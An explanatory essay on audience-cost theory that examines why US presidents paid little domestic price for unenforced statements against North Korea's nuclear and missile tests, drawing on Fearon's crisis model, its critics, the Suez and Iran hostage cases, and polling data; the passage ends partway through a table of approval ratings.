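# Audience costs and the low domestic price of unenforced US statements on North Korea

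## What US presidents said about North Korea's weapons and what happened next

Audience-cost theory is an account in international relations of why governments believe each other's threats. According to the theory, a leader who publicly threatens another state and then backs down loses support at home, and because everyone can foresee that loss, other governments take the threat seriously. US policy toward North Korea fits the theory badly. Since 1993, American presidents have said publicly that North Korea could not have a nuclear bomb, that the United States would not tolerate one, that a missile launch was unacceptable, and that North Korea would not develop a nuclear weapon able to reach America. North Korea built the bombs and flew the missiles. No president used force to stop it, and none appears to have lost much support at home for tolerating what he had ruled out.

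In a school example of audience costs, a principal tells parents that any pupil who uses a phone in class will lose it until the end of term. If a pupil then uses one, that is a crossing, and taking the phone away is enforcement. If the principal does nothing, some parents will think less of her. The audience cost is the part of that lost approval she would have avoided by never mentioning phones. It does not include complaints from parents who dislike phones in class and would have complained whatever she had said.

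A crossing is a North Korean test or launch that a US president had said was unacceptable or would not happen. Enforcement means carrying out the consequence that the president threatened or implied, above all by military force. The audience cost is the domestic support a president loses by making a threat and backing down, compared with never having made it. Presidents usually responded to crossings with sanctions or a United Nations resolution. But imposing sanctions while the arsenal grows amounts in practice to tolerating weapons that the president said he would not tolerate.

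### The statements and the crossings

North Korea has exploded six nuclear devices, in October 2006, May 2009, February 2013, January and September 2016, and September 2017. It launched a long-range missile in July 2006, flew its first intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, the class that can reach the United States) in 2017, and resumed ICBM launches in 2022.

| When and who | What the president said | What North Korea did | What the United States did |
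|---|---|---|---|
| November 1993, Clinton | North Korea "cannot be allowed to develop a nuclear bomb" | May already have had one by that December | Made a 1994 agreement in which North Korea promised to give up the bomb |
| May 2003, Bush | "We will not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea" | Kept its weapons (the CIA believed it had one or two) | Widened the talks to include its neighbors |
| November 2005, Bush | "a nuclear-armed North Korea will not be tolerated" | First nuclear test, October 2006 | UN sanctions and more talks |
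| 29 June 2006, Bush | "launching the missile is unacceptable" | Launched it on 4 July 2006 | Went to the UN Security Council |
| 2009 to 2016, Obama | Condemned "reckless action" (2009) and a "grave threat" (2016) | Four nuclear tests | UN sanctions, and a 2012 deal that soon collapsed |
| January 2017, Trump | Of a nuclear weapon able to reach the United States: "It won't happen!" | Flew ICBMs in July and November 2017 | Sanctions, then summits in 2018 and 2019 |
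| August 2017, Trump | "fire and fury" if North Korea kept making threats | Missile over Japan in August, sixth nuclear test in September | Sanctions, then the same summits |

Most of these statements name an outcome but no consequence, so one may doubt whether they were threats at all. Clinton made his in a television interview on 7 November 1993, which the Public Papers of the Presidents reprint as *Interview With Timothy Russert and Tom Brokaw on "Meet the Press"* (1993). Russert asked whether he would allow North Korea to build a bomb, and Clinton gave the answer in the table. When Russert then asked about a preemptive strike of the kind Israel had made on an Iraqi reactor, Clinton would not discuss specific options. He was specific on the next question, saying that a North Korean invasion of the South would be an attack on the United States, which had soldiers there. Clinton therefore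 attached a consequence to invading the South but none to building a bomb, which North Korea went on to do.

North Korea may already have crossed the line. On 12 December 1993 Clinton's defense secretary, Les Aspin, conceded that North Korea might have a weapon, as a speaker noted at a Heritage Foundation symposium, *The U.S. Response to Possible North Korean Aggression*. The same problem arose ten years later. In a White House joint statement (2003) of 14 May, George W. Bush and the South Korean president, Roh Moo-hyun, said they would not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea. Bush repeated this on 23 May beside the Japanese prime minister, Junichiro Koizumi. A reporter then said that the North Koreans already had the weapons he was refusing to tolerate, according to the Public Papers' text of *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi of Japan* (2003). Bush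 replied that China had joined the effort and that diplomacy could work. Tests and launches are better markers of a crossing than the state of the arsenal, because officials can argue for years about whether a hidden bomb exists, while a test settles the question publicly.

Bush and Koizumi promised "tougher measures" if North Korea escalated. They avoided defining those measures, according to the Lawrence Journal-World report *Bush, Japanese P.M. send N. Korea warning*. CBS News noted at the time that Washington had repeatedly refused to rule out military strikes, so the phrase carried some threat of force. But at the same news conference, Koizumi said Bush had been very clear that the response to North Korea would differ from the response to Iraq, which the United States had invaded two months earlier.

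In September 2005, the United States affirmed in a joint statement with North Korea and four other governments that it had no intention of attacking North Korea. Two months later, Bush and Roh issued the *Joint Declaration on the ROK-U.S. Alliance and Peace on the Korean Peninsula* (White House, 2005). They declared that a nuclear-armed North Korea "will not be tolerated", but added in the same sentence that the issue should be resolved "through peaceful and diplomatic means", which gave readers little reason to expect a US attack.

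The missile statement of 29 June 2006 is similar. As North Korea prepared a launch, Bush called it unacceptable, according to the White House transcript *President Bush and Japanese Prime Minister Koizumi* (2006). Koizumi said that the two countries would apply "various pressures" if it went ahead, and that it was best not to say which. Bush mentioned the United Nations, cooperation on missile defense, and the isolation North Korea would be choosing. North Korea launched the missile five days later, on the Fourth of July. In *Can Trump Enforce His Red Line on North Korea?* (2017), James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, used that episode and the October test to argue that such lines are easy to set and difficult to enforce.

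North Korea conducted its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, Korean time. In *President Bush's Statement on North Korea Nuclear Test* (2006), which the White House released that morning, within hours of the test, Bush called it unacceptable and asked for an immediate response from the Security Council. The test had crossed the earlier US red line against North Korea having nuclear weapons. Bush now drew a new one, saying the United States would hold North Korea "fully accountable" if it passed nuclear weapons or material to other states or groups.

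Two days later, according to the White House transcript, *President Bush press conference on the North Korea nuclear test* (2006), a reporter read the 2003 sentence back to Bush, slightly misquoting it as "a nuclear North Korea", and asked what he had to say now that North Korea had crossed that line. "That statement still stands," Bush said. Another reporter asked whether the government risked looking "feckless" by issuing such warnings regularly. Bush called it a fair question and answered that speaking plainly helped him rally other countries. A third asked whether he was ready to live with a nuclear North Korea, and he said no. The reporters knew that the outcome had not matched Bush's words, so if presidents escaped punishment, the reason cannot be that the breach was secret.

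Barack Obama's best-known statements came after the tests they addressed. In his *Remarks by the President on North Korea* (2009), he strongly condemned the "reckless action" of 25 May 2009. His written *Statement on the Situation in North Korea* (2009) called the test "not a surprise" and a matter of grave concern to all nations. The language was stronger in September 2016, when North Korea tested for the second time in a year after a run of missile launches. The *Statement by the President on North Korea's Nuclear Test* (2016) condemned that test in "the strongest possible terms". Obama himself had said less that he could be faulted for not enforcing, but the tests of those years still count as crossings because Bush had ruled out such weapons in the name of the United States and told reporters in 2006 that his words stood.

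In January 2017, before taking office, Donald Trump went back to prediction when he responded on Twitter to North Korean leader Kim Jong Un's announcement that an ICBM test was close. Acton observed that the tweet, taken literally, committed Trump to stopping North Korea from getting a nuclear missile that could reach America, but not necessarily to stopping the test. North Korea tested ICBMs that July. It is less certain that it could then have delivered a working warhead with one, so one could argue that the tests did not contradict the tweet. Acton had foreseen that Trump could more easily deny having said it.

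Trump's "fire and fury" warning of August 2017 was the most violent language in the series and the closest to a threat of war, but he tied it to further North Korean threats rather than to any particular test. On 29 August North Korea sent a missile over Japan. Trump tweeted the next day that "Talking is not the answer!", and within hours his defense secretary, James Mattis, told reporters that the United States was never out of diplomatic solutions. Both remarks appear in Epatko (2017), *Should the U.S. set a "red line" for North Korea?*, where two analysts advised against drawing red lines at all. Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution objected that a red line implies that crossing it will bring an automatic response and that anything just short of it is acceptable. Lisa Collins of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that North Korea would probably cross any line and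 that the United States would then have to respond in a way that was disastrous for its allies. North Korea conducted its sixth nuclear test, the last to date, in September.

### Why no president used force

Enforcing Trump's line would have meant, at a minimum, destroying North Korea's long-range missiles and the plants that make them. Acton saw two main dangers in that. The first was retaliation. Seoul is within range of a very large amount of North Korean artillery, and US bases in Japan are within range of North Korean medium-range missiles, some of which may already have carried nuclear warheads in 2017. Striking more targets at the outset would not have removed this danger, because it would have given North Korea more reason to fire its surviving weapons, and to fire them less discriminately. The second danger was that North Korea could rebuild, and almost certainly would, so the United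 States would have to occupy the country or bomb it again periodically.

Acton considered sanctions, Chinese pressure, military threats and limited strikes, such as blowing up a missile on its launch pad. He argued that these measures might strengthen the US position in negotiations but could not by themselves indefinitely prevent North Korea from acquiring an ICBM.

The artillery problem is much older than the missiles. In an undated clip from his presidency, which Grabien posted as *Bill Clinton Is Pressed on Inability to Stop North Korean Nuclear Program*, Clinton said that acting against North Korea was "easy to talk about and difficult to do", citing the two armies facing each other and Seoul, a very big city on the border. The nuclear risk grew over time. At the October 2006 press conference, a reporter suggested that early 2003, when North Korea's nuclear fuel was in one place, might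 have been the last chance for any president to destroy it, and asked whether Bush regretted letting it pass. Bush said he had used the moment to bring China, South Korea, Japan and Russia into the effort. Each crossing that a president let go made the next one more dangerous to punish. A strike in 2003 risked war with a country that had perhaps one or two bombs, and a strike now would risk war with one that has dozens.

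A president who weighed the embarrassment of backing down against the shelling of Seoul would have backed down even if the embarrassment were severe. The absence of enforcement therefore shows only that any audience cost was smaller than the harm from a war. Determining whether that cost was large, small or nil requires direct evidence of it.

Instead of using force, the presidents relied mainly on negotiation and sanctions. Clinton negotiated the 1994 agreement, in which North Korea committed to giving up its pursuit of nuclear weapons, as Bush recalled in *The President's Radio Address* (2006, American Presidency Project). Bush's administration concluded that North Korea was cheating on that agreement, and he turned to six-country talks and, after the first nuclear test, to UN sanctions. In 2009 Obama first sought a strong Security Council resolution and assured South Korea of American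 protection, according to the *Readout of President Obama's Calls with Republic of Korea President Lee Myung-bak* (2009, American Presidency Project). In February 2012 his administration traded food aid for a halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests. The deal collapsed after North Korea announced a satellite launch sixteen days later, which Washington regarded as a disguised ICBM test. Trump tightened sanctions in 2017 and then met Kim in person, until that diplomacy broke down in 2019. Joe Biden, in office when ICBM launches resumed in 2022, relied on sanctions and on military exercises with South Korea and Japan.

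### The position in December 2026

The Stockholm research institute SIPRI estimates that North Korea has around 60 warheads and nuclear material for at least 30 more, and that production is accelerating, according to *Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea's Little Rocket Man*, a Newsweek commentary (Croucher, 2026). South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said in January that the North makes enough material each year for up to 20 weapons. Outsiders cannot check these figures on the ground because international inspectors have not worked in the country since April 2009.

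North Korea has not conducted a seventh nuclear test in the more than nine years since its sixth, in September 2017. It has not promised to refrain from testing, and in September 2026 it dismissed an international appeal to stop as a "grave political provocation", according to CNA's *North Korea rejects call to halt nuclear tests* (2026). With 60 warheads, it may need tests less than it once did, so the pause is weak evidence that any American warning worked.

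The official US goal has not changed. In August, a State Department spokesperson said that the United States "remains committed to the complete denuclearization of North Korea", in an email that Yonhap quoted in *State Dept. reaffirms US commitment to 'complete' denuclearization of N. Korea* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio reaffirmed the goal with South Korea and Japan on 30 October. Trump also said in August that he would not have allowed the weapons, but he declined to tell a reporter whether he was approaching Kim again to seek denuclearization. When the G7 group of rich democracies restated the goal in November, North Korea's foreign minister, Choe Son Hui, called it an attack on her country's "constitutional rights", as Jooheon Kim (2026) reported in *North Korea's top diplomat denounces G7 for demanding denuclearization*.

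Trump offered to meet Kim Jong Un during his trip to Asia that month and got no public reply. He denied that Kim had ignored him, telling the New York Post that it was "just not really the right time". Days later, on 25 November, Kim toured two factories that make nuclear material, one of which was new. He called for more nuclear weapons and said his country's possession of them was "an irreversible reality". *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons*, an Associated Press report by Kim and Kim (2026), describes these events. Satellite images have since shown a large new facility under construction beside the main reactor at Yongbyon, the country's central nuclear site. Zwirko (2026) judged in *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex* that the facility probably serves Kim's call for more material.

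## How a public threat is supposed to bind a leader

Governments in a dispute have good reason to exaggerate how willing they are to fight. A president who would live with a North Korean bomb still gains if North Korea believes he would not. North Korea's leaders know this and can discount what he says. Audience costs could still make his public threats more credible, because they make a threat risky for a president who is bluffing and much less risky for one who intends to fight.

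Suppose a president values war at −100 and acquiescence (letting the other side have its way) at −10, in arbitrary units. If he has made no threat, he acquiesces. If he has publicly threatened war and backing down would carry an audience cost of 30, acquiescence is worth −40, which he still prefers to war. He fights only if the audience cost exceeds 90. Below that, the threat does not bind him, and an adversary who knows these values can ignore it.

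### Fearon's model of a crisis

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, gave the theory its standard form. He modeled an international crisis as a war of attrition, in which two states want the same prize, such as a piece of territory, and each can win it by holding out longer than the other. At every moment, each state can attack, back down, or escalate by staying in the confrontation and letting it grow.

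In *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, Özyurt (2014) sets out the payoffs in a crisis between two states. If either state attacks, both receive a negative payoff. If one backs down, the other takes the prize, and the leader who backed down incurs an audience cost, which starts small and grows for as long as the crisis lasts. Fearon assumed for simplicity that this cost rises at a steady rate, faster in some countries than in others.

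Suppose two states, A and B, both value a war at −100 and conceding at −10, like the president above. The audience cost of A's leader grows by 15 a day and that of B's leader by 9. After six days A's audience cost is 90, which makes backing down as bad as war, so A will not retreat from then on. B reaches the same point after ten days. If both governments know these figures, B should concede on the first day. After day six A will no longer be willing to retreat, while B will still prefer conceding to fighting. B will therefore have to concede by then, and each day of delay adds to its leader's audience cost. A wins, even though it is no stronger than B and fears war just as much, because its leader would suffer more at home for backing down.

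In Fearon's full model, neither government knows how bad a war would be for the other, but each can learn about the other from whether it keeps escalating. Suppose A could be facing any of 100 governments, of which 20 would rather fight than concede and 80 are bluffing. If 50 of the bluffers back down in the first few days as audience costs mount, 50 governments remain, and 20 of them would fight. The chance that A's opponent would fight has risen from 20 percent to 40 percent. A can infer this because escalating makes backing down later more damaging, and a bluffer is less willing to accept that.

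Özyurt calculated how quickly bluffers should concede in a version of the game where some governments never retreat. Let v be the gain from winning the prize, c the daily growth of a state's audience cost, and t the number of days so far. While a state waits, its audience cost grows at the rate c. If the opponent concedes first, the state gains v and avoids its accumulated audience cost, ct. Waiting and conceding are equally attractive when the opponent concedes at the rate c/(v + ct). With v = 50 and c = 15, that rate is 0.30 a day at the start and about 0.14 a day after four days. Bluffers are most likely to concede early, so the longer a crisis lasts, the more likely it is that both governments mean to fight.

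Fearon concluded that observable military strength has no direct effect on who backs down once a crisis has begun, because both governments already took it into account when they decided to enter. The outcome depends instead on their relative audience costs, and the state with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Fearon suggested that democracies have stronger domestic audiences than dictatorships and can therefore signal their intentions more credibly.

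That last step is weaker than the rest. In *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, Slantchev (2012) pointed out that nothing in the model connects audience costs to democracy, a link Fearon offered as a plausible working hypothesis. The model also assumes that audiences punish leaders for backing down, but doesn't explain why they would. According to Slantchev, theorists have found it quite difficult to explain why the penalty would arise when voters, opposition politicians and leaders all pursue their own interests.

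### Tying hands and sinking costs

A leader can also try to show resolve by spending money. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes between tying hands, which means creating a penalty that the leader faces only if he backs down, and sinking costs, which means spending money up front, whatever happens later. A public threat is the usual example of tying hands. Mobilizing troops sinks costs, because the money is gone whether or not they fight. In the school example, the principal ties her hands by announcing the phone rule to parents and sinks a cost by hiring someone to patrol the corridors.

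Of the two signals, only the threat changes the president's later incentive to fight. If the president in the example spends 20 on a deployment, war becomes worth −120 and backing down −30. The gap is still 90, so he is no more likely to fight than before. The deployment is informative only because a president who cared little about the outcome would not have paid for it. If he instead makes a threat that carries an audience cost of 20, war stays at −100 and backing down falls to −30. The gap narrows to 70, which gives him more reason to fight than he had before the threat.

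Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning that they never create a cost and then fail to respond to a challenge. He acknowledged that real leaders sometimes do, which the model left unexplained. American presidents have made many statements on North Korea that look like such bluffs. They also sank some costs, as in the military exercises with South Korea and Japan that Biden relied on, but their declarations that a bomb was unacceptable could only have worked by tying their hands.

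### When war is worse than any penalty

The most a president can lose at home is his approval, his allies in Congress, the next election and perhaps his place in history. If losing office is worth −60 to the president in the example, then backing down is worth −70 when it means certain defeat at the polls, and war is still worse at −100. He would back down, so North Korea would be right not to believe his threat.

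For a war that would expose Seoul to artillery and perhaps nuclear attack, a payoff of −100 may be far too mild. If war is worth −1,000 and acquiescence −10, the audience cost has to exceed 990. This threshold rose as North Korea's arsenal grew, while the political penalty American voters could impose stayed about the same. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect American threats to prevent a North Korean bomb to have been credible, even if presidents stood to lose a great deal by backing down.

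Voters may also punish a president for going to war. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, argued that earlier experimental work had not compared this penalty with the one for backing down. If going to war would also lose the president support worth 25 points, the value of fighting falls to −125, and the audience cost must exceed 115 before he prefers to fight.

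A smaller audience cost can still matter when the adversary is unsure how bad the president thinks war would be. Suppose he might value war at −30 or at −100, and an audience cost of 25 lowers the value of backing down from −10 to −35. He would then fight if he values war at −30, but would still back down if he values it at −100. The threat becomes somewhat more believable because North Korea might be facing a president who would carry it out. But this requires a real chance that the president thinks a war would do fairly little harm, which is hard to believe given how close Seoul is to the North Korean border.

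Kurizaki and Whang (2015), in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, estimated that audience costs can be so large that leaders may prefer war to concessions, especially in highly democratic states. But their data cover 1919 to 1939, when no adversary could answer with nuclear weapons. Slantchev doubts that leaders can incur penalties that large in practice. McManus, in her book *Statements of Resolve*, found that public statements influence adversaries most when a leader has the military and domestic political capacity to follow through. American presidents had the forces to attack North Korea, but could not do so without exposing Seoul to retaliation.

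Slantchev reduced Fearon's theory to five premises, and at least three of them fit the North Korean case poorly. Backing down must hurt a leader beyond the loss of whatever is in dispute, and this audience cost must rise as the crisis escalates. It must also be able to rise until the leader prefers war to conceding, which is doubtful when war could mean the shelling of Seoul. The leader must have no other way to coerce the opponent, but US presidents could turn to sanctions and Chinese pressure. Finally, the attempt at coercion must not make it harder for the opponent to concede. A public American demand probably does make it harder for Kim Jong Un, because he would have to be seen submitting to it.

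Özyurt adds that a stricter audience may leave a leader worse off. When the prize is worth little compared with the cost of attacking, the state whose audience cost grows more slowly can have the advantage in his model. That state's bluffers concede at a faster rate, so if it has not conceded, its opponent becomes convinced sooner that it never will. This weakens the case for a president always binding himself as tightly as he can.

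### Why large audience costs are hard to observe

Researchers see few examples of large audience costs because sensible leaders avoid incurring them, a problem called the selection effect. Imagine ten presidents who would each lose 2 points of approval for dropping a threat and ten who would each lose 20, none of whom wants a war. Only the first ten bluff, so a researcher who collects every dropped threat will find an average loss of 2 points, although the average for all twenty presidents is 11. Schultz (2001), in *Looking for Audience Costs*, used a formal model and simulations to show that tests based on observed penalties understate both the average audience cost and the difference between democracies and other governments.

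This kind of argument can protect a theory from any evidence. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) accepted that selection matters but thought that audience-cost theorists, including Schultz, took the point too far. In the theory, a public threat works because the leader runs a real risk of punishment for not following through. Leaders do sometimes fail to carry out their threats, so researchers can study what happens to them.

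North Korea is an unusual case because American presidents repeatedly left strong public statements unenforced over more than two decades, so any penalty they paid should be visible in the record. The selection effect remains, however, because presidents may have spoken freely about North Korea expecting voters to forgive them. If so, a small penalty for these statements would be a poor guide to the penalty for breaking a different promise, one that a more cautious president chose not to make.

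In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco tried to estimate the costs that leaders avoided as well as those they incurred. They took 179 pairs of countries from a database of military disputes and classified every month from 1993 to 2007 as peace, crisis or war. In their model, each country decides every month whether to act peacefully, make a threat or similar move, or attack, while looking ahead to what the other will do. A country incurs its audience cost when it backs down from a dispute that its opponent keeps going. Because this cost can't be observed directly, they searched for the value for each country that would make the recorded behavior most probable. The estimates depend mainly on how often a country starts disputes and how often it backs down from them.

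All the estimates were costs rather than benefits, and democracies had larger costs than autocracies on average. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco then used the fitted model to calculate what would happen if one country in a pair had a higher cost, counting each pair twice, once from each side. The country would back down less often in 78 percent of cases, and its opponent would back down more often in 75 percent. The country would also start more disputes in 81 percent of cases, because its leaders could expect the opponent to yield, while the opponent would start fewer in 84 percent. The deterrent effect was usually larger, and peace became more likely in 65 percent of cases.

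Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found that South Korea's audience cost was moderate for an advanced democracy and similar to North Korea's. They suggest that voters under constant threat leave their leaders free to avoid a damaging war. Israel and India, which also have long-standing enemies, showed the same pattern, and democracies with more rivals tended to have smaller audience costs.

These estimates are only indirect evidence about American presidents. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco measured the cost of backing down before the opponent does, whether or not the leader had made a threat. They held that cost constant through a dispute, while Fearon let it rise. They also warn that their figures cannot be compared with the approval effects found in survey experiments. A president could have a large cost by their measure and still lose nothing for calling a missile launch unacceptable and then going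 to the United Nations.

### Whether the statements were threats

To bind a leader, a threat has to be clear enough for voters to recognize when he has failed to carry it out. Ideally he specifies which act would trigger a response, what the response would be, and when it would come. A demand that a country give something up needs a deadline, because otherwise the country can always comply later, but a warning against a particular act doesn't need one because the response is due once the act takes place.

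| Statement | Act ruled out | Consequence named | When it would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, November 1993, on the bomb | Developing a nuclear bomb | None | Not stated |
| Clinton, same interview, on the South | Invading South Korea | The United States would regard it as an attack on itself | On invasion, by implication |
| Bush, May 2003 | Having nuclear weapons | "Tougher measures" if North Korea escalated | On escalation, not defined |
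| Bush, November 2005 | Being nuclear-armed | None, and a promise to use peaceful means | Not stated |
| Bush, June 2006 | Launching a missile | "Various pressures", in Koizumi's words | On launch |
| Bush, October 2006 | Passing nuclear weapons or material to others | The United States would hold North Korea "fully accountable" | On transfer |
| Obama, 2009 to 2016 | None beforehand, in his best-known statements | None | Not stated |
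| Trump, January 2017 | Developing a nuclear weapon able to reach America | None | Not stated |
| Trump, August 2017 | Making further threats | "Fire and fury" | On further threats |

Only Clinton's warning about an invasion both named a clear act and came close to promising war, and North Korea has not invaded. Bush's warning of June 2006 also named a clear act, so it was clear when to judge whether he had followed through, but neither he nor Koizumi committed himself to a particular response. Trump's "fire and fury" statement threatened a violent response to North Korean threats, but North Korea makes threats so often that nobody could say which one was supposed to trigger it.

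Snyder and Borghard note that the literature on audience costs generally deals with threats made during a crisis, not commitments made well in advance. By that standard, Bush's 2003 and 2005 statements were mostly declarations of policy. The 2006 missile warning and the August 2017 exchanges come closest to what Fearon modeled. Even these lacked the steady escalation of his model, in which a leader keeps raising the audience costs of backing down until he would rather fight.

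Vague threats are normal. Snyder and Borghard cite a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing (1977), who found no case where a threat committed a government that was not already committed. Leaders typically left open the time, place and nature of their response, and often the act that would trigger it. Almost all clear ultimatums came from leaders who had decided to fight.

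Vague wording gives a leader several ways to avoid carrying out a threat, and presidents used most of them on North Korea. He can say that the opponent's act was not the kind he had warned about, as Trump could have done after the ICBM tests of July 2017. He can say that a milder step, such as UN sanctions, has fulfilled the threat. Or he can say that the real response is still to come, which was roughly Bush's position in October 2006, when he told reporters that his earlier statement still stood.

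### The record of crises since 1945

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs where they seemed most likely to appear, in crises after 1945 in which a democracy had threatened an authoritarian government. They studied four closely: Suez in 1956, the Sino-Indian war and the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and the Iran hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981. They gave four reasons why the audience-cost mechanism is rare.

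1. Leaders think it imprudent to commit themselves unambiguously.
2. Voters care more about the substance of a policy than about whether a leader's deeds match his words.
3. Voters care about their country's reputation and honor whether or not the leader has made an explicit threat.
4. Authoritarian governments on the receiving end do not see the threatening leader as bound by his voters in the way the theory requires.

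Suez is their clearest evidence for the second reason. After Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal, Britain and France issued an explicit ultimatum at the end of October 1956. It gave Egypt and Israel 12 hours to pull their forces back ten miles from the canal and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, but on 6 November, after the United States threatened to cut off financial help to Britain, they stopped without getting what they had demanded.

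Neither British Prime Minister Anthony Eden nor French Prime Minister Guy Mollet suffered much politically for stopping the Suez operation. In August 1956, 59 percent of British respondents approved of the government's handling of the dispute, and after the cease-fire 53 percent agreed with Eden's handling of the situation in the Middle East. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of his health, and his party won a larger majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with Mollet rose from 29 percent before the crisis to 39 percent in March 1957. Most people in both countries had never favored force. In a British poll in September 1956, 49 percent opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum and 34 percent supported it. The opposition Labour Party attacked Eden for threatening and using force but hardly criticized him for stopping.

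Suez is a useful comparison because the 12-hour ultimatum to Egypt was much clearer than anything US presidents said about the North Korean bomb. If that ultimatum brought Eden so little punishment at home, there is little reason to expect much for a phrase like "will not be tolerated". But public relief at escaping a war can hide a penalty for inconsistency. Snyder and Borghard recognize that judging such a case requires comparing it with what would have happened without the threat, and no poll shows how popular Eden would have been had he not issued one.

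The Iran hostage crisis shows how easily other kinds of punishment can be mistaken for an audience cost. After Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, President Jimmy Carter's approval first rose from 32 to 61 percent. By January 1980, 58 percent of Americans thought he should have acted more strongly. This discontent preceded his statement on 17 April that if sanctions failed, the only remaining step would be some sort of military action. A rescue mission failed a week later, he took no further military action, and he lost the November election.

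Voters had turned against Carter's policy months before he made the threat. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that his actions toward Iran had fallen short of his threats, although pollsters had not asked that exact question. Most of the damage looks like an incompetence cost, the support a leader loses because the outcome looks like a failure, whatever he said beforehand. Even that loss was hard to separate from the effect of the economy, and only 8 percent of voters said the hostages had been the main influence on their choice.

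The Sino-Indian war is more contested. In 1959 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, published his diplomatic correspondence with China over their disputed border. The letters caused an outcry, India refused concessions, and the two countries went to war in 1962. Snyder and Borghard argue that Indians opposed concessions because they saw China as an aggressor and expected to win, not because Nehru had put his credibility at stake. In *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, a longer version of his article, Slantchev argues that the same events support Fearon, because publishing the letters ruled out a settlement that might have been possible in private.

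The disagreement is partly about what counts as an audience cost. Snyder and Borghard mean only the penalty for failing to do what one threatened. Slantchev also includes the punishment of a leader who stirs up the public during a crisis and then acts against its wishes. Nehru may have risked punishment for defying the public but not for failing to carry out a threat. The narrower meaning is more useful for the statements on North Korea, because the question is what penalty presidents faced for saying one thing and doing another.

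### Whether vague threats show that leaders fear the cost

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), which covers a dozen crises among great powers. According to Slantchev's summary, he argued that democratic leaders avoid statements that would tie their hands, that their opponents take little notice when they make one, and that other factors better explain how the crises ended. His cases include the Eastern Crisis of 1878, when Britain confronted Russia, and the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain confronted France over the upper Nile.

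Slantchev replied that Trachtenberg had conceded more than he realized, because leaders would have no reason to avoid clear commitments unless breaking one would hurt them. He also thought it contradictory to argue that leaders avoid public commitments because they are constraining, yet opponents are right to ignore them. He took counterexamples from Trachtenberg's own material. In the Second Moroccan Crisis of 1911, Germany's foreign minister, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, deliberately roused nationalist feeling, and by Trachtenberg's account the government paid "a huge political price" when it accepted a humiliating outcome.

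Applied to North Korea, Slantchev's reply would mean that Bush and Koizumi declined to define their "tougher measures" because they feared embarrassment if they failed to take them. That is possible, but leaders may be vague for other reasons, some of which Slantchev grants. A clear threat can provoke the opponent to attack or prepare for an attack, or draw in other countries. Snyder and Borghard add that a leader who commits himself before learning how far the opponent will go may end up in an unnecessary war. When Bush promised in November 2005 to proceed by peaceful means, he was speaking jointly with the president of South Korea, whose capital would have been the first target of North Korean retaliation. That alone could explain the promise.

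Presidents who fear audience costs can also say very little. Baum (2004) argued in *Going Private* that when a crisis has modest strategic stakes, American presidents tend to forgo the benefits of public threats and conduct policy out of the public eye. On North Korea, they went public repeatedly. They used strong adjectives but left the consequences undefined, which suggests that they wanted to sound resolute without having to act, though it does not show whether they feared voters or war more.

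### What the North Korean record could show

Historical cases may never settle the matter. In *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, Gartzke and Lupu argued that the lack of documents in which leaders discuss tying their hands proves little, because a leader who planned to do this would be unlikely to write it down. They thought researchers should instead test the weakest parts of the theory, above all its assumption that the public knows enough about a crisis to notice when a threat isn't carried out. The press knew about Bush's threat, but that doesn't show that ordinary voters did, and the mechanism depends on their knowing.

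The best evidence for audience costs would be people who opposed a war with North Korea before the president spoke, then turned against him because he did not carry out his threat. Snyder and Borghard call this kind of evidence a smoking gun, and they found no clear case of it in any post-1945 crisis. Comparing how presidents fared after different North Korean acts could provide weaker evidence. Bush had ruled out the missile launch of July 2006 just beforehand, while Obama had drawn no comparable line shortly before the nuclear test of May 2009. If presidents lost more support after the acts they had ruled out most clearly, and critics quoted their words against them, that would be some evidence for the theory. It would not be strong evidence, because there are only a handful of cases and the presidents differed in many other ways.

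Finding no loss of public support would count against the theory only if the statement was clear, the public had heard it, and nothing else was keeping the president's support up at the time. "Fire and fury" was the most widely heard statement in the series, while Bush's missile warning came closer to being clear. If support did not fall after either one, that would be evidence against the claim that any strong public statement creates large audience costs. It would not refute the narrower claim that a president would lose much support by abandoning an explicit ultimatum, because no president gave North Korea one over its bombs or missiles.

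Much of the record is not evidence for or against the theory. North Korea's decision to keep testing does not show that presidents faced no domestic penalty for unenforced threats, since Kim could have expected them to accept a large penalty rather than go to war. A fall in support among voters who had wanted a strike all along would not support the theory either, since a president who had said nothing and done nothing would have disappointed them too.

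## What the lapses cost presidents in polls, elections and reputation

If a president incurred an audience cost when North Korea crossed a line he had drawn, his approval rating should have ended up lower than if he had never drawn it. Nobody can observe that difference directly, but a large penalty would normally make the rating fall soon after the crossing, and published polls show whether it did.

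### Approval before and after the crossings

The table compares polls taken before and after each crossing by the same pollster, because pollsters use different methods. Bush's figures come from the list of his ratings in Gallup (2006). Trump's are Gallup's weekly averages, as reprinted in Jones and Saad's *July Wave 1* (2020). Obama's come from Pew Research Center's *February 2013 Political Survey* (2013).

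| Crossing | President | Poll before | Poll after | Approve (%) | Disapprove (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launches, 4 July 2006 | Bush | 23–25 June | 6–9 July | 37 → 40 | 60 → 55 |
| First nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | Bush | 6–8 October | 9–12 October | 37 → 37 | 59 → 57 |
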